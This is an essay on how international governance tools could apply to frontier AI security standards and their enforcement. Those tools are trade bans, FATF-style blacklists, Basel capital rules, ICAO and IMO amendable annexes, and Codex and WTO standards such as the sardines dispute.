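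Under a 1990 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, rich countries also cover developing countries' compliance costs, and they had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Developing countries had to reach the same end point but got more time to do it. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

The effect of the trade ban is hard to separate from that of the money. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the economist Ulrich Wagner's finding that early ratifications caused later ones because of the trade restriction. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that had liberalised their trade tended to ratify the protocol's amendments faster. Both findings suggest that trade mattered, but neither shows that it would have been enough to bring in countries that could not afford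 the substitutes.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no trade ban and no penalty that other members could impose effectively. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to one. Members could suspend an offender from trading emission permits, but Barrett doubted that they would, because suspension would have changed the price of permits and hurt some countries that had obeyed the rules.

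Ozone was also an unusually easy problem. Barrett calculated that protecting the ozone layer was worth so much and cost so little that every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no other country did. The companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. The trade ban and the fund had to win over poorer countries and stop production from relocating, but on this reading they never had to force a leading producer to give up something it wanted to keep.

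### Blacklists for money laundering

In 1989 the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight money laundering. Its forty recommendations, such as making banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, are not a treaty. The FATF has only about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the recommendations, most of them through regional bodies.

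Assessors from other countries grade both a country's laws and its results. A country with bad grades usually gets about a year to improve. If it fails, FATF can place it on the "grey list", which means the country has agreed to a plan of reforms and FATF is monitoring its progress. FATF puts the worst cases on a blacklist and asks governments to take measures against them. In recent years the blacklist has contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

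When FATF lists a country, much of the penalty comes from banks, which check payments to and from that country more closely or stop handling them because they fear trouble with their own regulators. FATF itself does not impose fines.

Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) studied records of international bank payments and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent. These estimates can't fully separate the effect of grey-listing from the effect of the problems that led to it, and some of the lost money may have been illicit funds that FATF wanted to stop.

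Listing also seems to change laws. FATF named 23 jurisdictions on its first blacklist in 2000 and 2001, and all had done enough to come off it by October 2006. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries outlawed the financing of terrorism sooner than others. In a field experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,000 emails to firms in 182 countries, posing as customers who wanted an anonymous company. Firms in tax havens, which had faced years of outside pressure, asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States.

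Critics usually say that listed countries have little say in the rules. FATF's members write the standards and decide by consensus which countries to list. For many years South Africa was the only African member, while African countries often made up a large part of the grey list. FATF partly accepted the criticism in October 2024, when it decided not to prioritise the least developed countries for listing unless they posed a significant risk.

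Members can also end up on the list, as Türkiye did in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but the most powerful are less likely to. In 2016 assessors found the United States non-compliant with the recommendation on identifying the real owners of companies, but its other grades were good enough to keep it off the list. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023. Ukraine repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but it had not done so by late 2025.

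A list like the one kept by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) could name states that let AI developers store powerful models without adequate protection. Insurers, investors and cloud companies might then scrutinize business with those states more closely, as banks do with countries on FATF's list. But FATF's assessors grade countries against forty recommendations, and no equivalent set exists for AI.

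### How bank capital rules spread

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets rules for banks but has no blacklist. Central bankers from ten large economies founded it at the end of 1974, after the collapse of Herstatt, a West German bank, left banks in other countries unpaid. Its best-known rules concern capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors suffer any. The committee's 1988 accord set minimum capital at 8 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk.

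The accord was not legally binding, and each member's regulator had to write it into national rules. Regulators hesitated to act alone, because a bank that must hold more capital can lose business to foreign competitors. In January 1987 the United States and Britain ended the deadlock by agreeing on a common capital standard between themselves. Other countries understood that their banks might have to meet it to keep operating in New York and London. Japan, whose banks were expanding abroad with relatively little capital, reached an agreement within the year, and the wider accord followed.

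More than a hundred countries eventually adopted the 1988 Basel rules on bank capital, though only about a dozen had written them. A bank from a country with weaker rules could be refused a licence abroad, and lenders charged it more. The Basel Committee did not admit China, India, Brazil and other large emerging economies until 2009.

Like FATF's approach, this one is hard to enforce against the most powerful members. A regulator in New York can keep out a small foreign bank more easily than it can discipline the European Union. In December 2014 the committee's reviewers judged the EU's version of the newer rules, Basel III, to be "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept the main exemptions they had criticised.

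### The G7 proposal of June 2026

The heads of leading AI companies proposed similar arrangements to G7 leaders over lunch in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body led by the United States, working closely with other democracies. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing" and to analyse capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic reportedly wanted the countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and to exclude China.

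An OpenAI official told reporters afterwards that the standards could become a way to keep access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The G20 set up the board after the 2008 crisis to coordinate financial regulators.

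Access was a concern because the US government had just shown that it could cut it off. On 12 June it had ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on national security grounds. According to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), the order was aimed at foreign users, but Anthropic shut the models down worldwide without notice. French President Emmanuel Macron asked for wider access to Mythos, arguing that Europe needed such tools to defend its infrastructure. Under the compromise being discussed, a group of "trusted partners" would get the models if they accepted conditions on use and oversight.

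The leaders agreed to share data and to work towards impartial evaluations and common methods of assessing AI models. They did not set a required level of security or a penalty for failing to meet one.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, replied two weeks later in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). He urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the result is enforceable. Otherwise, he argued, it is "only a suggestion, not a standard". His models for enforcement are FATF's blacklist and the national regulators who enforce Basel III.

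Wheeler is right that enforcement made the difference in finance. But he dates the creation of the Basel Committee to after the 2008 crisis, which makes the precedent look faster than it was. The committee took almost fourteen years after its founding to agree on its first capital standard. The standards Wheeler has in mind would mostly deal with competition, such as by giving other companies access to computing power. A G7 body could enforce them strictly without doing anything to prevent the theft of a model.

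A club of seven would also face FATF's problem of legitimacy. Barrett warned that blunt trade penalties backing a treaty others consider unfair may only provoke retaliation, and Bitter sees China's absence as the main weakness in any claim to speak for the world. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that the largest companies can most easily bear the cost of tests and audits, so standards they help write could keep smaller competitors out.

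### What members could withhold from outsiders

A ban on exporting chips to non-members is the closest equivalent to the CFC trade ban, since no one can train a frontier model without large numbers of chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and American companies design the leading ones. A country with no chip industry would find it very hard to replace this supply. But a ban wouldn't affect chips that an outsider already owns. It is also a less credible threat than the CFC ban, which protected members' own producers, because it would cost members sales. Members may also get little warning if chips reach outsiders. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took only about four months.

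Access to models is easier to switch off, and a government can restore it as soon as the other side complies. Threatening to cut it off suits allies that depend on American systems. But after the June order, other G7 members had more reason to fund their own alternatives, and each alternative weakens the next threat. Rewarding good security with access is also awkward, because every additional user of a powerful model might misuse it.

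Third, members can deny outsiders the right to sell in their markets. The EU's AI Act already keeps non-compliant systems off the European market. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares it with a proposal by Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify countries and members would refuse imports from those that failed. The ban would also cover goods whose production relied on AI from an uncertified country. The Montreal Protocol's parties planned a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and dropped it when experts judged it impracticable. Finding out whether a foreign factory used a particular AI model to design a car part would probably be even harder.

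A ban on the AI systems themselves is more workable. Coastal states enforced a safer oil tanker design in much the same way, by closing their ports to ships without it. But tankers have to enter ports to earn money, while a developer can use its best model internally for months, or supply it only to its own government, without customs officers ever seeing it.

### A target with its own industry

All three penalties work by exploiting a country's dependence on others. Countries such as Kenya and Chile depend on others for chips and models, and would probably accept reasonable rules to keep getting them. But they host no frontier developers, so their joining the treaty would reduce the risk only by denying developers a place to move to.

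China has its own developers, a large home market and a growing chip industry. Finke estimates that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions may have slowed Chinese companies, but they have also given those companies a strong reason to replace American suppliers. There was no agreement for China to join, so the restrictions don't show whether such pressure could bring it into one. The United States wanted to deny China the technology. A penalty can change a state's policy only if the state knows how to end it, and the United States never offered to lift the restrictions if China adopted a security standard.

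A strong outsider also weakens the penalty for everybody else. In the model with 100 states, an outsider loses 0.05 for each member. If a rival supplier could make up half of that loss, it would fall to 0.025 and the tipping point would rise to 100 members. Joining would then never be worthwhile, because there are only 99 other states. This is roughly the danger if the American-led Pax Silica group and China's World AI Cooperation Organization become competing sources of chips and models.

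It would also be difficult to put pressure on the United States. Taiwan makes its chips, and a Dutch company is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones, but Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on the United States for their defence and are unlikely to cut it off over a treaty. The EU is a large market for American developers and can refuse to let them sell an unsafe model in Europe, but it has no comparable power over what they do in a laboratory in California.

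If the United States and China did agree on a standard, an outsider would have almost nowhere else to buy chips or frontier models. Finke expects the members of such an agreement to press other states to sign. They would have a strong motive, because a serious competitor outside the agreement might give them legal grounds to leave it. The bank capital rules spread in a similar way. The United States and Britain, which had the leading financial centres, settled on a standard first and then used access to their markets to get other countries to adopt it. But they were close allies with similar worries about their banks, and neither had to be coerced into the deal.

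## Treaties whose technical rules can be updated without a new treaty

Even if the United States and China agreed on a security standard for AI, they would soon have to change it, because developers release new models every few months. Ratifying changes to a treaty can take much longer. The update to Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, still lacked enough ratifications after eight years. Some treaties avoid this delay by putting their technical rules in annexes that a standing body can revise. States ratify the treaty's duties once, and revisions to the annexes take effect without another round of ratifications. Civil aviation and shipping have worked this way for decades, and nearly every state belongs to both systems.

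### How aviation rules change

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), better known as the Chicago Convention, entered into force in April 1947, after 26 states had ratified it. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that now has 193 member states. The members elect a 36-state Council, which adopts standards and recommended practices under Article 54 on matters such as pilot licensing and accident investigation, and attaches them to the convention as annexes. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 of these provisions, including those in six related sets of procedures.

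At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), expert panels draft a new standard, and two thirds of the Council must vote for it. The standard then goes to all the members and becomes effective unless a majority of them register disapproval, as ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices* explains. ICAO has 193 members, so blocking a standard takes 97 objections.

A proposed ICAO standard usually takes about two years to be adopted, and airlines may get several more years to comply. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, but ICAO's standard on tracking airliners every 15 minutes did not apply until November 2018. ICAO's Council can also act much faster. In February 2016 it banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft because of the fire risk, and the ban took effect on 1 April.

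Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state may depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary, but it must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. This duty does not cover recommended practices, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. If a mountain airport has no room for the standard safety strip beside its runway, for example, the government can keep the airport open and notify ICAO, so that foreign airlines know that the runway lacks the standard strip.

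Opting out can have consequences abroad, though. Article 33 obliges states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If a government made its pilot exams too easy, other countries could stop accepting its pilots' licences.

### Audits and airline bans

For about fifty years, ICAO had no regular way of finding out whether states applied its standards. After accidents increased in the late 1980s and 1990s, it began auditing its members in 1999. The auditors assess how well a government supervises aviation, not how safe each airline is. They work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the 2020 edition, and calculate a score:

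$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{questions answered satisfactorily}}{\text{questions that apply to the state}} \times 100$$

A state with 700 applicable questions and 490 satisfactory answers would score 70 percent. The average rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, and ICAO put it at 69 percent in 2025. The averages for particular parts of the job vary a good deal (all figures are percentages):

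| What auditors assess | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2014 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | 67.9 | 82.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | 34.5 | 61.0 |
| Continuing inspections | 58.6 | 63.1 | 34.5 | 48.5 |
| Fixing the problems found | 55.1 | 57.1 | 28.5 | 35.7 |

West and Central African states now have better aviation laws than the world average, but they are still far behind in making airlines and airports fix problems. Checking only whether a party to an AI treaty had passed the right law would not reveal a similar gap between law and enforcement.

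Scores can also fall. When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 states had improved by an average of 21 points and 39 had declined by an average of 15. In 2025 it identified 2,862 deficiencies and closed 985, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). It carried out only 15 audits that year, so some published scores are old, and officials are considering time limits on them. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited six of its members, including Somalia and Yemen.

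Just over 60 percent of audited states have an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. If a state without one has reported no differences, it may not have checked for any.

In 2025 airlines had four fatal accidents in about 38 million flights. ICAO attributes the long decline in accidents partly to its audits, but also to better technology and other measures, so the audits' own effect is hard to isolate.

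At first, ICAO needed each state's consent to publish that state's audit results. FlightGlobal's *ICAO publishes safety 'white-list' of aviation states* reported that more than 140 of the then 190 members had agreed. Anyone can now compare countries' scores online. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, if auditors find a "significant safety concern", meaning a government's supervision is seriously inadequate, ICAO sends the details to every member so that each can decide what to do.

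Member states can bar a foreign airline from their airspace, although ICAO itself cannot ground one. Article 1 of the Chicago Convention recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, and a scheduled foreign airline needs that state's permission to enter.

In 2015, ICAO announced a significant safety concern in Thailand. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented its airlines from starting new American services. Thailand created a new aviation regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until April 2025. The European Union went further with Indonesia, banning all of its airlines in 2007 and lifting the last of the bans in 2018.

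### Tacit acceptance at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, administers the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). This treaty covers the construction, equipment and operation of merchant ships. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had accepted it. IMO adopted amendments in six different years between 1966 and 1973, but IMO's *Conventions* reports that none received enough acceptances.

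In 1974, states adopted a new convention that included all these amendments. It needed ratification by 25 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, and entered into force in May 1980. A safety rule from 1966 could therefore take almost fourteen years to become binding.

A government that did nothing had counted, in effect, as a vote against each amendment. The 1974 convention reversed this for most technical rules. Under its "tacit acceptance" procedure, a government that does nothing accepts the amendment:

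1. Two thirds of the parties voting in IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopt the amendment. Every party to the convention can take part.
2. The parties have two years to object. The committee can change this period by a two-thirds vote, but cannot make it shorter than one year.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
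4. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

IMO adopted a set of changes to its rules on life-saving equipment in May 2014. According to the treaty record published by the UK government (2020), the deadline for objections was 1 July 2015 and the changes entered into force on 1 January 2016, about nineteen months after adoption. IMO says this usually takes 18 to 24 months.

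The tonnage rule gives extra weight to the states whose ships have to comply. SOLAS has almost 170 parties, so it takes nearly sixty of them to block an amendment by number of parties. But Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40 percent of the world's tonnage, and could block an amendment by tonnage if one or two other large registries joined them.

The state where a ship is registered (its flag state) is mainly responsible for enforcing the rules, and IMO cannot enforce them itself. But governments can inspect foreign ships in their ports. An inspector normally accepts a valid safety certificate, but if there are clear grounds to think the ship does not match it, the inspector must keep the ship in port until it can sail safely. Under a 1978 protocol to SOLAS, parties must also not treat ships from non-party states more favourably. A shipowner therefore gains little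 by registering in a country that has not joined.

### Why nearly every state joined

International shipping and aviation depend on access to other states' territory. Those states have the legal authority and practical means to turn ships and aircraft away, so the treaties didn't need to add a penalty like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Membership is also cheap. ICAO estimates that the lowest annual contribution for 2026 to 2028 will be about 67,000 Canadian dollars.

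Joining these treaties did not require governments to open their armed forces to foreign inspectors either. The Chicago Convention excludes military, customs and police aircraft, and SOLAS excludes warships. An airliner is fairly easy to tell from a fighter jet, but a government could use the same AI model for office work and for military planning.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of a port

When a company runs a model in one country for customers in another, the customers' government can tell internet providers to block the service, or fine the company if it has money there. Blocking the service is somewhat like turning an unsafe ship away from a port so that it can't sink in the harbour, but it protects the country less, because an attacker abroad can still use the model to break into the country's banks or help design a pathogen that later reaches it. The block mainly stops law-abiding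 customers from using the model.

AI models are also harder to inspect than ships. A port inspector can go aboard and look at the lifeboats. A foreign regulator with ordinary access to a model can test how it responds, but needs the cooperation of the developer or its home government to learn who can copy the model's weights or what a more capable unreleased version can do.

If someone steals a model's weights or the developer publishes them, there may be nothing left to turn away, because people can run copies on their own computers and no government can recall them all.

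The best physical point of control for frontier AI is probably the large data centre where a company trains or runs its models. It is expensive, hard to move and subject to the law of the state where it stands. Governments can inspect foreign ships that visit their ports, but they have no automatic right to inspect a data centre in another state and no routine occasion to do so. A treaty could create such a right, perhaps modelled on nuclear inspections, but the host state would have to agree.

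Supplier states have a different kind of control because they can withhold access to models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that future regulations might limit access to powerful AI in places that govern it badly. This would be the reverse of an airline ban, since the supplier would withhold its product rather than the customer refusing it. Like a ban on chip exports, it would have little effect on a country with its own industry.

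States could still use tacit acceptance for an AI treaty. The treaty might require each party to make developers protect their models against a class of attacker described in an annex, and a committee could revise the description and the required defences. If objections were weighted by computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could probably block any change alone, since it hosts most of the world's AI computing power. The US government might insist on a rule like this before joining.

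A state that exercises its right to object to an aviation rule risks the loss of its airlines' foreign routes. It could reject an AI annex and keep its developers free of the rule without risking a comparable loss.

Even the quicker procedure may be too slow. Finke estimates that Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones, so Chinese developers would probably match the newest American model around a year before an amendment written for that model entered into force. An AI body would need an emergency procedure closer to the one used for the battery ban, which took effect in less than six weeks.

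### Proposals that borrow from aviation and shipping

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds several proposals to combine features of ICAO with those of nuclear, climate and physics organisations. It also mentions that all of them face an obstacle because governments do not yet agree on the risks of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima produced a unified response.

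Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation that would both set the standards and certify countries. It could be part of the UN or independent of it, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that it would not have to be an organisation of governments. Like ICAO's auditors, it would assess how well a state regulates its companies. This makes the inspectors' job manageable, but a good score would not prove that every developer in the country was secure.

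The most detailed recent example is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event started by the Chinese government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. Of the more than 70 named contributors, several work for Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, and others are at universities in Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia. None is from a leading American AI developer. Although the paper appeared on a preprint server in November 2026, the date on its cover is a year earlier, and it does not take account of the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 or the scientific panel's first report.

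The paper recommends a United Nations platform, with a mandate from the General Assembly, to coordinate existing bodies, set standards and have some power to oversee how they are implemented. Conventions could gradually add binding duties. Countries would jointly test frontier models and share information about incidents. In an emergency, they could suspend dangerous research, stop a deployment or restrict the flow of money and technology. The paper cites ICAO and IMO as examples of how to harmonise standards, audit compliance and investigate accidents, but warns against simply copying them.

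World Internet Conference contributors recognise that negotiations last years, while AI development cycles last months or even weeks. To address this, they propose that international standards organisations regularly review AI safety standards, and that major economies take the lead in recognising each other's test results and certificates.

The framework does not specify how many states would have to approve a revised standard, when it would become binding or whether a state could opt out. These details would matter more to a state deciding whether to join than the list of functions. In the 1960s, SOLAS had a body that met regularly and adopted amendments, but the amendments did not take effect because too few governments accepted them. A schedule of reviews would not prevent the same thing from happening with AI.

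### Consent to rules that do not exist yet

The main objection to these arrangements is that they weaken democratic control. A parliament approving a treaty cannot read the rules that a committee will write years later. Tacit acceptance makes this worse, since a country can acquire a new obligation without a vote at home. Most ICAO members also have no seat on the Council that adopts the standards.

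A state's silence on a new standard may not mean that it agrees, either. ICAO reports that a third of its members have trouble setting up procedures to keep their aviation laws up to date. Some of them may fail to object to a new standard because nobody has studied it. This problem could be worse for AI. The World Internet Conference paper cites a UN finding that 118 of the 193 UN members took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. The paper proposes hearings to review how major decisions are made, to prevent what it calls "legitimacy deficits". Hearings could expose an unfair process, but they would not give national parliaments a vote.

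Defenders can reply that parliaments agree to the delegation itself. *Convention between the United States of America and other governments* (1944), the official American copy of the Chicago Convention, records that the Senate advised ratification in July 1946, when the text already gave the Council power to adopt standards. States can also object to an amendment, file a difference, or leave the treaty. SOLAS does not allow tacit acceptance of changes to its main articles or to the chapter on surveys and certificates, so its basic terms cannot change just because states fail to object.

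This reply is convincing for lifejackets but weaker for AI, where setting a technical number can mean making a political decision. If a committee lowered the capability level above which companies had to stop training, it could close down a line of business or change the military balance. Legislators will reasonably want to make that decision themselves. They could set the level of protection and the limits on the committee's power, and let the committee choose the tests and security controls needed to achieve it.

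This division would be hard to maintain in an emergency, because a newly discovered danger might require a lower limit within weeks. A treaty could let the committee impose one immediately but make it expire after a year unless national legislatures approved it. But a necessary limit could then lapse because a legislature was too busy or too divided to vote.

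## How voluntary technical standards become obligatory

A committee can write rules that companies have to follow without any power from a treaty. Its standard is voluntary at first, but a law may later refer to it, a trade tribunal may use it to judge a country's own rules, or buyers may insist on it. For example, the large card companies have had a common standard for protecting customers' card numbers since 2004. No treaty obliges a café to protect those numbers, but a café that wants to take the companies' cards must accept the standard by contract.

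For AI, this route would avoid ratification. But a standard gets its force from whoever adopts it, and adopters may care about something narrower than preventing a catastrophe. A hospital that buys an AI system will want the supplier to protect patients' records, but it has much less reason to ask whether the supplier's unreleased model could help someone design a pathogen.

### From a European food code to a worldwide one

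In the 1950s, differences between European countries' rules on food additives and labels hampered trade. Austria pushed for a common code, and in 1958 a European council began to write one, the Codex Alimentarius Europaeus. Three years later the council proposed that two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, take over its work. They set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which first met in 1963 and now has 189 members, including the EU.

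For three decades governments could take or leave the Codex standards. There was a procedure for formally accepting them, but governments made little use of it. That changed in January 1995 with the World Trade Organization (WTO), because every WTO member has to accept two agreements that give international standards legal weight:

- The Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures covers food safety and animal and plant health, and names Codex as the source of food standards. WTO tribunals presume that a national rule is lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. A country that wants more protection needs a scientific justification.
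- The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers most other product rules. Under Article 2.4, members must use relevant international standards as a basis for their own rules, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Votes in the Codex Commission now had consequences for trade. In July 1995 the Commission voted 33 to 29 to approve limits for growth hormones in beef, against the EU's wishes. The United States then challenged the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban and put up with American trade sanctions worth about $117 million a year.

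The two agreements restrain countries whose rules are stricter than the international standard, or just different from it. They do not oblige a country without a rule to adopt one. If a standard for AI security existed, a government might be able to use trade law to challenge another that demanded more than the standard, but it could not challenge one that demanded nothing of its developers.

### How Peru used a Codex standard against Europe

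The best-known dispute over Article 2.4 was about canned fish. A European regulation of June 1989 reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru cans a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard from 1978 also reserved the plain name for the European species, but it let sellers call the others "X sardines", where X is a country, a region, the species or its common name. Peru could not use that name in Europe either, and on 20 March 2001 it requested consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute.

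The Appellate Body's report, WTO's *European Communities* (2002), took the legal questions one at a time:

1. Was the European rule a technical regulation, and so subject to the agreement? The EU argued that its rule dealt only with *Sardina pilchardus*. The judges answered that by reserving the name for one species, the rule also regulated the others.
2. Could Article 2.4 apply to a rule from 1989? Yes, because the rule was still in effect after the agreement came into force.
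3. Was the Codex text a relevant international standard? The EU objected that nobody had shown that Codex adopted it by consensus. The judges held that the agreement did not require consensus.
4. Had the EU used the standard as a basis for its rule? It had not, since the rule contradicted the standard.
5. Would the standard have been ineffective or inappropriate for the EU's aims, such as protecting consumers from confusion? A lower panel had made the EU prove this. The Appellate Body put the burden on Peru, but found that Peru had met it, because the evidence did not show that consumers in most EU countries associated "sardines" only with the European fish.

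Peru won in September 2002. The following July, the EU changed its regulation to let sellers use "sardines" together with the scientific name of the species. In a little over two years, a small exporter had changed the law of one of the world's largest markets with the help of a Codex standard. European governments had probably thought the standard harmless when Codex adopted it. Governments that ignore the committees now writing AI standards risk having to change their own laws in a similar way.

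### Who writes the standards for AI

Four bodies do most of this work:

| Body | Who takes part | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Joint committee SC 42 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | National standards bodies, which appoint experts | Terms, risk management, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Governments, with companies as members that have fewer rights | Networks, and ways to establish where images and video came from |
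| ETSI, a European telecommunications standards institute | Companies, public bodies and researchers, which join directly | Protecting AI systems from attack |
| JTC 21, a joint committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies from 34 European countries | Standards for the EU's AI Act |

An international standard can also become a European one, because ISO and the IEC have agreements with CEN and CENELEC that let the organizations develop texts together or vote on them in parallel.

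JTC 21's standards have the most direct route to legal force. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It also has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Since 1985, EU product laws have typically stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. The European Commission requests a standard, the committee drafts it, and the Commission checks the draft. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard".

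A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators must start from the assumption that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The maker of the hiring software could use its own methods instead, but would then have to show that they satisfy the law. The standard remains voluntary, but most companies will probably follow it because the alternative takes more work and is less certain to succeed.

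### The missed deadlines

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One reason was that Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

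In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures under which a draft that passed its public consultation, known as the enquiry, would skip the usual final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measures as exceptional and temporary, and says JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version.

The first standard, EN 18286, was approved in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management system for providers of high-risk AI, covering how they document, control and maintain an AI system over its life. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was almost three and a half years after the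 original request, and the other standards were still unfinished.

An amendment to the law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028. Its preamble gives the delayed standards as one reason (EU, 2026). A legislature that relies on a committee for the details thus gives that committee some influence over when the law applies. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if a standard is late or inadequate, but in February 2026 it said it was not planning to.

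European standards take an average of six years to develop. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to reduce this to four. Even four years would be long enough for developers to release many generations of models, and is much longer than the roughly eighteen months that a tacitly accepted shipping rule needs.

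### Whether companies dominate the committees

Companies that will have to follow a standard often help write it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, found in January 2025 that 55 percent of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society. That July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration, that a few large companies dominated the work.

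The European Commission replied that, in a questionnaire from March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two counts may differ partly because a consultant with corporate clients could be counted as either corporate or independent. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and participants who use what they heard in a meeting aren't allowed to reveal one another's affiliations without consent.

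The Commission also argued that the work requires industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. A group representing small businesses leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The EU helps pay for other interests to take part, with an average of €1.37 million a year for the main consumer group and €366,000 for the trade unions. That money covers standards for every kind of product, and a large AI company could spend more on a few engineers.

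On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the process more transparent.

The Commission reviews standards and can refuse to cite weak ones, which is a real safeguard. It would be less reliable for frontier AI, because few people outside the leading developers know which defences work or what a new model can do. A standards committee might write requirements that nobody could meet if it excluded those developers, or simply adopt their existing practices if it were mostly made up of them.

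### What the existing standards cover

Standards for AI differ in what they try to control, and a company could meet several of them without limiting what its models can do:

| Purpose | Main example | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Managing an organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) and EN 18286 (2026) | Whether the company has the required procedures and follows them |
| Securing AI systems against attack | ETSI EN 304 223 (2025) | Whether the company has taken a list of protective measures |
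| Limiting dangerous capabilities | None from the four bodies | Nothing yet |

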